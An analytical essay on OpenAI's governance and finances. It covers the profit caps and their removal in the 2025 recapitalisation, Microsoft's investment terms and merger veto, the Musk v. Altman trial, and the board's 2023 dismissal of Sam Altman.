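*The Economist*'s *Non-profit motives* reported in 2023 that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that favoured investors. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the technology news site *The Information* had reported the same increase, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The filing by Musk's lawyers also describes a 20% annual increase, but in the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment. It is therefore fairly well established that at least one cap was due to rise, but less clear that all of them were.

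If the increase compounds, a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten. In the worked example, nine annual increases would raise the first-round cap from 100 times the investment to about 516 times, or $5.16 billion on a $10 million investment. In the case of extraordinary success, the investor could then keep the whole $5 billion, including the $4 billion that would have gone to the nonprofit under the original cap.

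None of these accounts identifies who approved the change. OpenAI GP, which the nonprofit owned, managed the companies that took the investors' money, so someone acting for the nonprofit probably agreed to it. The change moved future profits from the charity to investors, so under the 2019 rule, directors without a financial stake should have made the decision. Neither the press reports nor the filing describes such a vote.

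### Investments that depended on a new structure

In their May 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said the investments from its recent rounds were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They did not give the deadlines or explain what investors could do if OpenAI missed them.

Press reports agree that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, committed $30 billion to the March 2025 round and that at least some of it depended on the restructuring, but they disagree about how much. Obsolete's *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power* reported that SoftBank could claw back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. The Daily Upside described the whole $30 billion as contingent on the change, and Tom's Hardware reported that completing it cleared the way for the full amount. The reports also differ on whether SoftBank would have demanded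 a refund or withheld money it had not yet paid. A refund would be harder for OpenAI to manage, since it might already have spent the money on computing.

The terms of the October 2024 round are less certain. Obsolete also wrote that investors could claw back "tens of billions" if OpenAI missed its deadlines. But even if the round's entire $6.6 billion was refundable, adding SoftBank's $10 billion gives only $16.6 billion. "Tens of billions" would be right only if more of SoftBank's money was at risk than the same article reported.

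OpenAI's lawyers made the difficulty of raising money a main argument for the restructuring. They wrote that for-profit rivals were spending tens of billions of dollars, that OpenAI could not offer investors ordinary shares, and that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds as a result. The structure was also hard to follow. Fortune (2024) described a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit company.

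Obsolete questioned this account because Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than OpenAI planned to accept. Both could be true, since many investors may have declined while others offered more than enough, especially if they expected the structure to change. Obsolete's earlier article, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, argued that investors probably objected more to the caps than to the complexity. They would have had little reason to press for the caps' removal unless they expected OpenAI's profits to exceed them.

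The lawyers' argument was also partly circular, because OpenAI agreed to the investors' conditions and then cited them as a reason to change its structure. The directors were in the best position to weigh the caps against the money before OpenAI accepted the conditions, though they may have believed that nobody would invest enough on any other terms. The letter does not mention whether the nonprofit board approved the conditions in advance.

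### The $97.4 billion bid

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. This raised the question of how much the nonprofit should receive in return.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which in practice meant its assets. The offer was about 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI four months earlier. The board rejected it.

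A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations later mentioned Musk's bid in a petition asking California's attorney general for a proper valuation of the charity's assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the bid was a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising, citing a news report that Musk would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. They also argued that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant, because the board had by then decided to keep control of the company and there was no change of control to price.

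The lawyers had good reason to be suspicious of the bid, since Musk owned a competing AI company. A charity's directors can also reject a high price if they think the buyer would serve the mission badly. But the bid made it harder for the board to give up control cheaply, because the directors would have had to explain accepting a smaller payment. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers opened the way for potentially damaging evidence about the bid at his trial by failing to object to a document.

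### The board keeps control but gives up the caps

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The board had consulted civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups had opposed the original plan.

The profit caps would still be removed. Obsolete reported that SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. This suggests that SoftBank could accept nonprofit control as long as it got ordinary shares with uncapped returns.

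Obsolete offered another reason investors seemed comfortable with the revised plan. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, while a PBC's directors must balance the two. The nonprofit could dismiss those directors but could not change their legal duties while they served.

The May plan would abolish the profit caps, one of six safeguards that Not For Private Gain identified in the old structure. Not For Private Gain found that the other five were still at risk under the plan.

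### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation exchanged its old claims for 26% of the new company's stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive significant additional stock through the warrant if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. PitchBook (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

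A tax filing has since given values for both parts. The Foundation held $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, apparently the warrant, at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun the year with about $14 million on hand.

Whether this was a good exchange depends largely on how much profit OpenAI eventually makes. The table compares the two arrangements, using the $261 billion total for investors' caps and the 2% share from the filing by Musk's lawyers. It assumes that the caps do not rise and that the Foundation's 26% is never diluted. It leaves out the warrant and the investors who joined after 2023.

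| Total profits paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better with ordinary stock up to about $353 billion, but beyond that it would have done better under the caps, by a margin that grows quickly.

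Critics have focused on the high end of this range. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. He cited financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps limited investors to about $272 billion, close to the figure in the court filing. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, put the loss at tens or hundreds of billions. It noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had promised to return "all but a fraction" of the value to the world.

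The highest estimate depends on a higher valuation than OpenAI had at the time. Investors valued the whole company, including the nonprofit's interest, at about $500 billion. For the nonprofit to have lost $250 billion after receiving $130 billion, its old claim must have been worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A loss of $500 billion would have required a claim worth more than the whole company. Mowshowitz had in mind a stock market listing at $1 trillion, and he argued that most of OpenAI's possible profits lay in outcomes above that level. By November 2026 investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, which makes such outcomes more plausible.

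The reported 20% annual increase could weaken the critics' case considerably. If it applied to all the caps, ten increases would raise the investors' total from $261 billion to about $1.6 trillion. The nonprofit would then receive only about $20 billion of the first $1 trillion, compared with $260 billion from 26% of the stock. If it applied only to Microsoft's 2023 investment, the point at which the two arrangements are equal would rise from $353 billion to about $770 billion. The nonprofit may therefore have lost much of its claim in 2023, two years before the exchange that critics objected to.

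OpenAI responds that the Foundation now has resources it can use much sooner, has a larger share in moderate outcomes, and could become the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That last outcome depends on the warrant or on other investors selling, since Microsoft received about 27% of the stock. OpenAI also pledged that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on preparing society for AI's disruptions, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, though it held its new stock for only the last two months of that year.

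A safer stake can be a reasonable choice for a charity, because the old claim might have paid almost nothing for many years, leaving little to spend on medical research. The critics' best reply is that the caps were meant for the extreme case in which one company captures an enormous share of the economy. The public would then have the strongest need for a claim on that company's profits, and 26% is a much smaller claim than the nonprofit had before.

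### Did the old investors' caps have to go?

Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he argued that this was no reason to lift the caps on money OpenAI had already received. Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that SoftBank had bought in at such a high valuation that a 100-fold return was hard to imagine, while early investors such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel stood to gain more from the removal of the caps.

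Mowshowitz also doubted that investors would have asked for refunds, because those who had bought at a valuation below $200 billion would have given up a large profit when the company was worth $500 billion. This is a good reason to doubt that they would have asked, but they could still have used the threat of a refund request to negotiate. SoftBank may also have been able to withhold money that OpenAI was counting on.

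OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft better explains why the old caps were also removed. The restructuring went ahead only after the two companies agreed, and Microsoft had little reason to accept a worse position. Its capped interests, worth at most $92 billion before any annual increases, became stock that OpenAI valued at about $135 billion, with no limit on future gains. Even Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI might have left itself no choice.

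The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the exchange. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the California memorandum, the board said the terms were fair, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but welcomed the nonprofit's continued responsibility for safety.

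In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not have to decide whether the nonprofit had received a fair price.

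## Did OpenAI's board properly oversee the Microsoft investments?

The public evidence is too limited for a confident answer. It shows what Microsoft received in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and that at least one director voted for the largest of these deals, but much less about what the directors read, when they first heard the terms, or whether they looked for better ones. A 2026 trial touched on these questions, but the court ruled only that Elon Musk had sued too late.

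Most of the evidence comes from that lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who had donated about $38 million, accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he helped found, and Microsoft of helping them. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave a more neutral account of the undisputed facts in her January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

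### What Microsoft received

In each deal, Microsoft invested in OpenAI's for-profit business in return for a capped share of its profits. It also signed or amended a joint development agreement covering computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit was a party to that agreement, alongside its subsidiary.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
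| Most Microsoft could receive | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
| Rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive licence to one model for a year | Any model developed during the agreement | Everything developed before or during the agreement |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Microsoft staff allowed at OpenAI | None reported | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |

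The sums, the caps and the 2019 licence come from the judge's ruling. The details of the later licences come from the filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a local news report on the trial, also gives the figure of 20 staff and reports that Microsoft will be entitled to place one employee at OpenAI for every ten OpenAI has.

The ruling confirms that the cap's 20% annual increase applied at least to Microsoft's 2023 investment. By January 2028, the increase would have raised the cap on that investment to about $124 billion, at the nonprofit's expense.

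Even without the increase, Microsoft did not see its cap as much of a limit. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI agreed to Microsoft's request to leave the size of the promised return out of the public announcement. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the terms were good for the charity, so the board had to.

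The 2019 agreement also made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud supplier and barred OpenAI from releasing the licensed model as open source during the year. OpenAI's founders had planned to share their technology openly, so this was a small concession on the mission. The later licences covered far more. OpenAI kept the right to sell products based on its own technology, which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described at the trial as integral to the nonprofit's mission.

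The most important protection for the mission was a clause that denied Microsoft commercial rights to any AGI OpenAI built. Willison (2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements and quotes the 2019 announcement that OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's negotiators kept this exclusion through all three deals, even as Microsoft's investment grew tenfold. The 2025 recapitalisation then gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause ended altogether on 27 April 2026.

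### Microsoft's power to block a merger

OpenAI's charter promised that if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, put this "merge and assist" promise at the top of a list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations, and Altman agreed to it.

That account comes from a *New Yorker* article, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to the article, Amodei discovered in June 2019, as the deal was closing, an added provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Tech Brew also describes the veto, but its source is the same article.

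Amodei now leads a competitor, so his account of the argument with Altman may be biased. But there is separate evidence for the veto. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo, also dated June 2019, that described Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included mergers, dissolution, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Each needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so OpenAI needed its consent for all of them.

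Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Michael Wetter, one of its executives, testified that it had "zero voting rights". That was true of the board, but Microsoft's veto gave it power over some of the decisions that mattered most to the mission. OpenAI could still have kept its charter's promise by no longer training competing models and offering a rival its help. But it could not have merged with that rival unless Microsoft agreed, and Microsoft would have had billions of dollars of possible profit to lose.

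The approval rights also outlasted the 2019 deal. Wetter testified that they covered the conversion of OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit's directors therefore needed Microsoft's consent for the 2025 recapitalisation, which put Microsoft in a strong position to negotiate its own share.

It isn't clear whether the directors knew about the veto before the 2019 deal closed. The memo shows that someone at OpenAI had explained the veto in writing, but GeekWire does not identify who received the memo. If the directors received it, they could have weighed the veto against the $1 billion; otherwise, they may have believed the charter's promise was intact.

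### Who negotiated, and what the directors knew

Altman was OpenAI's main negotiator throughout. In March 2018 he told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, a year before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. He later called Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI director, "instrumental" in getting the first Microsoft deal done. Hoffman was also on Microsoft's board, as Fortune noted. A director of two companies can be very useful in bringing them together, but owes duties to both. Coverage of the case does not report whether Hoffman took part in OpenAI's decision.

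In February 2021, as the second deal neared completion, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and to leave it enthusiastic about investing again. A chief executive may reasonably offer concessions to keep an important partner. But if the directors had reviewed only the term sheet, the deal that closed in March could have been noticeably worse for the nonprofit than the one they saw. The board could have used a delegation of authority to limit how far Altman could move from the term sheet. Neither company publicly disclosed the investment until January 2023.

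A year later, in February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One objective was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit ...". OpenAI may have worried that controlling a business with large outside investors would endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption. Still, Altman was discussing with an investor whether his own board should remain in control. The judge did not record whether the directors had authorised that conversation, though prior authorisation was especially important on this subject.

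The prospect of another Microsoft investment began to influence OpenAI well before there was a contract to approve. Mira Murati, who then led OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships, testified that Altman told her it was important to reach a revenue target of $100 million to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded the team that sold its products. A company may already have changed its priorities to win a deal like this by the time its board votes on it.

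Negotiations over Microsoft's $10 billion investment began in the summer of 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in a deposition that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board that summer, so the directors had seen some of the most valuable technology that Microsoft would be licensing. They were less well informed about products. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch that November from social media.

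Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, voted to approve the 2023 deal, Piedmont Exedra reported from the seventh day of the trial. The trial coverage describes no other individual vote on a Microsoft investment. OpenAI's lawyers drew attention to her vote because Musk had called the 2023 deal the point at which the other founders "stole the charity". Zilis had worked for Musk at three of his companies and has four children with him, so she would have been well placed to notice if the deal had obviously betrayed the charity he helped to found.

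However, her vote is weak evidence of how well the board reviewed the deal, because it doesn't show how long the directors discussed it, which documents they had, or whether they considered other investors. According to Lopatto (2026), a lawyer at the trial asked Zilis about a text she had sent Musk, which said that the structure was not maximum profit and that Microsoft was not in control. She said it was "not in my neurons". The text suggests that she thought the terms protected the nonprofit, but it doesn't show what she based that on.

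Neither the judge's ruling nor the trial coverage describes a board vote on the 2019 or 2021 investments, though the board may well have held one each time. OpenAI promised Microsoft in writing that both the nonprofit and its subsidiary had the authority to sign. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, if they still applied, required the board or its delegate to authorise the nonprofit's contracts. But a written promise of authority protects the other party, and a company can give one without a full discussion by its directors. Lawyers in the case have unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, which may include board papers. McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, was a director during all three deals and would be an obvious person to ask.

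Microsoft's directors received the $92 billion projection in a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, the company's president, with a footnote about the 20% annual increase. OpenAI's directors needed a similar calculation showing how much the nonprofit would give up at different levels of profit. The trial coverage mentions no such document. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that none existed, since Musk's lawyers had no reason to show that the board was well informed.

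### Schizer's case against the board

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a large nonprofit, as an expert on how charities normally govern themselves. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume facts that Molo expected to prove and to give his opinion of them. Schizer did not investigate what had happened at OpenAI.

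Based on those assumptions, Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft investment and the 2025 recapitalisation. In his view, the nonprofit had not adequately evaluated what it received in return, and he questioned whether the transactions were fair to it.

Criticism of the board's process requires different evidence from criticism of the price. A charity that sells a building without an appraisal has been careless even if it gets an excellent price, but showing that the price was unfair requires an estimate of the building's value. Schizer could therefore criticise the board's process without valuing OpenAI, but his criticism depends on Molo's assumptions about what the directors did. It is better supported for 2023 than for 2025, when, according to OpenAI, the board had independent financial advisers.

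Randall Jackson cross-examined Schizer. Piedmont Exedra described Jackson as a Microsoft lawyer, but Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked on OpenAI's defence, lists Jackson among OpenAI's lawyers. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) also attributes part of the questioning to an OpenAI lawyer.

Jackson began by pointing out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board's responsibilities were. Field and Lopatto report that OpenAI's side also asked whether Columbia University was neglecting education and research because it earns about $2 billion from hospital operations and has a $16 billion endowment.

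Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had fulfilled its responsibility.

### The defence's evidence

OpenAI called Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University, to show that its structure was normal. Hemel had examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. Some subsidiaries were larger than their parents, and he gave the example of the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had.

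Hemel's survey is good evidence that a charity can own a large business without abandoning its purpose, but it is less relevant to the Microsoft deals. A charity that wholly owns a subsidiary keeps all of its profits, and nobody else can veto its plans, whereas OpenAI's directors had to decide how much of the profit to sell and which decisions to share. The survey, as reported, did not compare the OpenAI nonprofit's 2% share of early profits under the 2023 terms with what other charities had accepted.

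John Coates, a Harvard law professor, disputed Schizer's claim that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and testified that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. This seriously weakens Schizer's claim about fairness, because he could not show how much the nonprofit had lost. It weakens his claim that the board failed to do its own analysis less, because the directors had the company's forecasts and could have paid for a valuation.

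The jury did not hear OpenAI's detailed rebuttal on finance. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, prepared it as written testimony for a later phase of the trial, in which the judge would have decided on remedies, but the verdict stopped that phase before it finished. He was responding to an expert for Musk who had calculated that OpenAI and Microsoft made between $79 billion and $135 billion in wrongful gains. Compass Lexecon, which supported Strebulaev's work, describes the subject of the testimony but not its conclusions, so its description can't show whether the 2023 terms were fair.

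Nadella defended the terms as a reward for risk. He testified that Microsoft had to divert scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams and could have lost its entire investment. He also told the court that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI and that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", GeekWire reported. An investor who might lose $10 billion will ask for a large share of any success. If OpenAI had no other source of money, its directors had little room to bargain.

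Nadella also said that Microsoft, as a for-profit company with a responsibility to its shareholders, negotiated the best deal it could get. Nobody should have expected Microsoft to protect the charity, so that job fell entirely to OpenAI's board and executives.

On cross-examination, Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, so his answer is evidence only that he knew little about its charitable work. Other Microsoft executives testified that the company had done extensive due diligence and found no agreement with Musk prohibiting its investments. Those checks concerned Microsoft's legal risk, not whether the deals were good for the nonprofit.

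### Why the court never ruled on the deals

The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The judge accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Musk sued in August 2024. One of his claims was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit they should return. The statute of limitations allowed two years to bring that claim from when he knew or should have known the relevant facts, so the claim was too late if that was before August 2022.

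Musk argued that he had not understood the extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, when it announced the $10 billion Microsoft deal. But Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". In January 2026, the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question to a jury.

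The verdict therefore depended on what Musk knew and when he knew it. The court did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust with binding conditions, whether the 2023 deal had broken those conditions, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped break them. It also did not rule on the disagreement between Schizer and Coates.

Even a victory for Musk might not have settled whether the directors were careful enough, because his main claims were about the purposes attached to his donations. A board can study a deal thoroughly and still break a promise to a donor. Musk and Zilis had also made a claim closer to the board's own conduct when they sought an injunction. They accused OpenAI of self-dealing, meaning a transaction in which its own directors had a financial interest. In March 2025, the judge ruled that they had no standing to bring that claim because neither was still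 involved with OpenAI.

Compass Lexecon's account of the case, published three days after the verdict, does not mention an appeal. In any appeal, Musk would need to win on the deadline issue before a court could consider the Microsoft deals.

### Does a $200 billion stake show good oversight?

Jackson's argument is strong. By 2019 OpenAI had raised only about $130 million in donations, and seven years later the nonprofit had a stake worth over a thousand times as much. Microsoft's money and computers helped make that possible. If the directors had rejected the investments, OpenAI might have fallen behind its competitors, leaving the nonprofit with a much larger share of a company worth very little.

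A good result can follow a careless decision. When the directors approved the 2023 deal, nobody knew what OpenAI would be worth in 2026, and Nadella testified that Microsoft's return could just as easily have been zero. If OpenAI had failed, the board's oversight would have been no worse, because the directors would have read the same papers and cast the same votes. The Delaware Supreme Court took a similar view in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, finding Trans Union's directors grossly negligent even though they had sold the company for well above its market price.

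The $200 billion that Jackson cited in defence of the 2023 deal is also a poor measure of that deal. It reflects the 26% stake that the nonprofit received in the 2025 recapitalisation in place of its claim under the 2023 terms. That stake was worth about $190 billion at OpenAI's pre-money valuation of $730 billion in early 2026. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received most of its money only after investors had reached their caps, which a witness speaking for OpenAI put at "north of $250 billion" in total.

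Schizer's reply raises the question of what else the board could have obtained, such as Microsoft's agreement to give up the 20% annual increase in its cap. OpenAI had some bargaining power in January 2023 because ChatGPT had just become an enormous success. But it also had an urgent need. Altman told Nadella that month that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity". Microsoft might have agreed to give up the increase, or it might have walked away. Without a record of what the directors asked for, neither Schizer nor OpenAI can show whether the board could have obtained more money or better terms.

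The nonprofit also gave up things that the value of its stake cannot account for. Jackson asked what OpenAI could not do for lack of money, but some of the limits in the Microsoft agreements were not financial. If a safer developer had been close to building AGI, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's permission to merge with it, however rich the nonprofit had become.

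## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive in 2023, and what did fundraising have to do with it?

In November 2023, ten months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Press reports linked the dismissal to his efforts to raise money for other companies, but the directors did not give this as a reason in their reported testimony. Money had more to do with his return five days later. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that his dismissal put in doubt, and Microsoft offered to hire them all.

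### Why a board depends on its chief executive for information

Outside directors see little of a company's daily work. Executives write most of what directors read and decide which problems to bring to them. A director can ask for a contract or a forecast, but only after learning that it exists. Fundraising is especially hard to follow because much of it takes place in private conversations that leave no record.

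David Schizer, Musk's expert on charities, told the jury that one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, Piedmont Exedra reported. Directors must rely largely on the chief executive for the information they need to do this. Tasha McCauley testified that she joined OpenAI's board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But that structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

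### What former directors said under oath

Helen Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley listed similar concerns, along with complaints from senior staff, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

The best-documented example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which McCauley and Toner both learned about from social media. According to GeekWire, McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was less surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Field and Lopatto reported that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern.

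Altman described ChatGPT's launch as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. He largely accepted their account of what happened but disagreed about how much it mattered. The launch mattered for fundraising because ChatGPT's success strengthened OpenAI's position in its talks with Microsoft.

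The directors learned more when other executives went to them directly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed this in testimony, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Much of his information reportedly came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

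Some of the more specific accusations have weaker support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Toner also said in a 2024 interview, not under oath, that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she dated this to October 2023, after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

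Altman denied deceiving the board and, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The verdict did not settle who was right. Musk's side chose which evidence against Altman to present, but the criticism came from four witnesses. Two of them, Sutskever and Murati, had supported his return in 2023, although both later founded AI companies.

### Altman's fundraising that autumn

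In the weeks before his dismissal, Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars for two ventures outside OpenAI. One, code-named Tigris, would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. The other would make an AI device with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that he had spoken to SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. He had not yet formed the chip company, and talks were still early. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Courted Investors For AI Chip, Device* dates his trip to the Middle East to October.

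OpenAI was meanwhile arranging a tender offer, led by Thrive Capital, for employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. SoftBank wanted to take part, but OpenAI put it on a waiting list for a later sale. According to two of Fortune's sources, Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures in the meantime. An investor hoping to buy OpenAI shares later might back Altman's chip company to stay on good terms with him. But the chip company could have lowered OpenAI's computing costs, so backing it was not necessarily against the nonprofit's interests.

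It isn't clear how much the board knew about this. An unnamed person told reporters that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman using OpenAI's name to raise money, and worried that the new companies might not be governed the way OpenAI was. If so, at least some directors knew about the talks, but this doesn't establish whether Altman told them, how much detail they had, or whether they had agreed to let him continue. The trial coverage doesn't mention any testimony on these points.

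A rule requiring prior authorisation for OpenAI's own fundraising might not have helped, because the chip company was a separate business. The board would have needed a rule on executives' outside ventures. The trial coverage does not describe what the directors knew about the employee share sale, which may not have needed a board vote under the Aestas agreement.

### The directors' reasons and the reporters' inferences

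The theory that fundraising contributed to the dismissal came mainly from reporters. The Japan Times (2023) wrote that Altman's ambitions "may have also played a role". The table compares this theory with the other explanations, including the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty and resistance to oversight | Toner and McCauley | Sworn testimony |
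| Lying and setting executives against one another | Sutskever | Memo to the board, confirmed under oath |
| Loss of trust, not finances or safety | WilmerHale | Summary published by OpenAI |
| Disagreements over safety, speed and commercialisation | An unnamed person | Press reports |
| Fundraising for outside ventures | Reporters | Inference, partly from unnamed sources |

Within days, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision was a breakdown in communication, not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's financial, business or safety practices. His memo and WilmerHale's findings count against the theory that the directors acted to stop a particular deal. The chip talks could still have added to the directors' distrust, particularly if they heard about the talks from someone other than Altman.

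### Five days in November

According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), four of the six directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The four were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, held the other two seats.

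The four directors told Murati that night. At noon on Friday they told Altman and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before they told him. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as OpenAI's president that day. The head of research and several other researchers resigned too.

Microsoft had an alternative ready by Saturday evening. Satya Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who wrote that the company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary and could file the papers on Monday morning. In his deposition, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares.

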